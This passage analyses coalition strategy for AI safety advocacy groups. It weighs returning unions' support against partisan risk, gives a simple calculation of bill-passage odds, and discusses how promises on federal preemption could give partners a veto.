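Encode, SAG-AFTRA and the teachers' union all have other bills to pass. A safety group that accepts their help can save political capital this year by refusing every request in return, on the ground that deepfakes or layoffs are outside its mission. But it could have less the following year, and may find nobody willing to testify for its next frontier AI bill.

Suppose a union's support adds 5 percentage points each year to a frontier bill's chance of passing, and returning the favour takes safety group staff time worth 2 points a year. Over three years, a group that returns the favour gains 3 × (5 − 2) = 9 points, while a group that refuses gains 5 in the first year and nothing afterwards. Refusing is better only if returning the favour loses the group more than about 3.3 points a year. A letter of support would rarely do that, but a joint advertising campaign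 might.

Endorsements can also hurt a group politically. Jesse Crosson of Purdue University finds that American interest groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to unite their party's coalition. Crosson discussed the subject on a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Its host, the political scientist Matt Grossmann, noted that building coalitions within one party has historically not been the most effective way to change policy. If a safety group returned every progressive partner's support with an endorsement, Republicans could reasonably conclude that it was on the Democrats' side, even if all its own bills dealt only with frontier risk.

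A safety group could also help its partners in other ways. If it has technical staff, it can explain to a union how a scheduling algorithm works, or find an expert witness for a child-safety hearing. It may also be able to introduce its partners to Republican offices. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition with members from both parties if they see bipartisanship as a sign of likely success. A safety group that has kept its Republican contacts can therefore offer something that a progressive ally may lack.

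Partners may ask for a promise about future deals instead of an endorsement, and that promise can give them a veto over later bills. A safety group that promises to oppose all federal preemption, for example, gives the AFL-CIO a say over every frontier bill in Congress. If the group instead promised to oppose any preemption of state laws its partners support on workers, children and consumers, it could still accept a federal law that replaced only the states' frontier rules.
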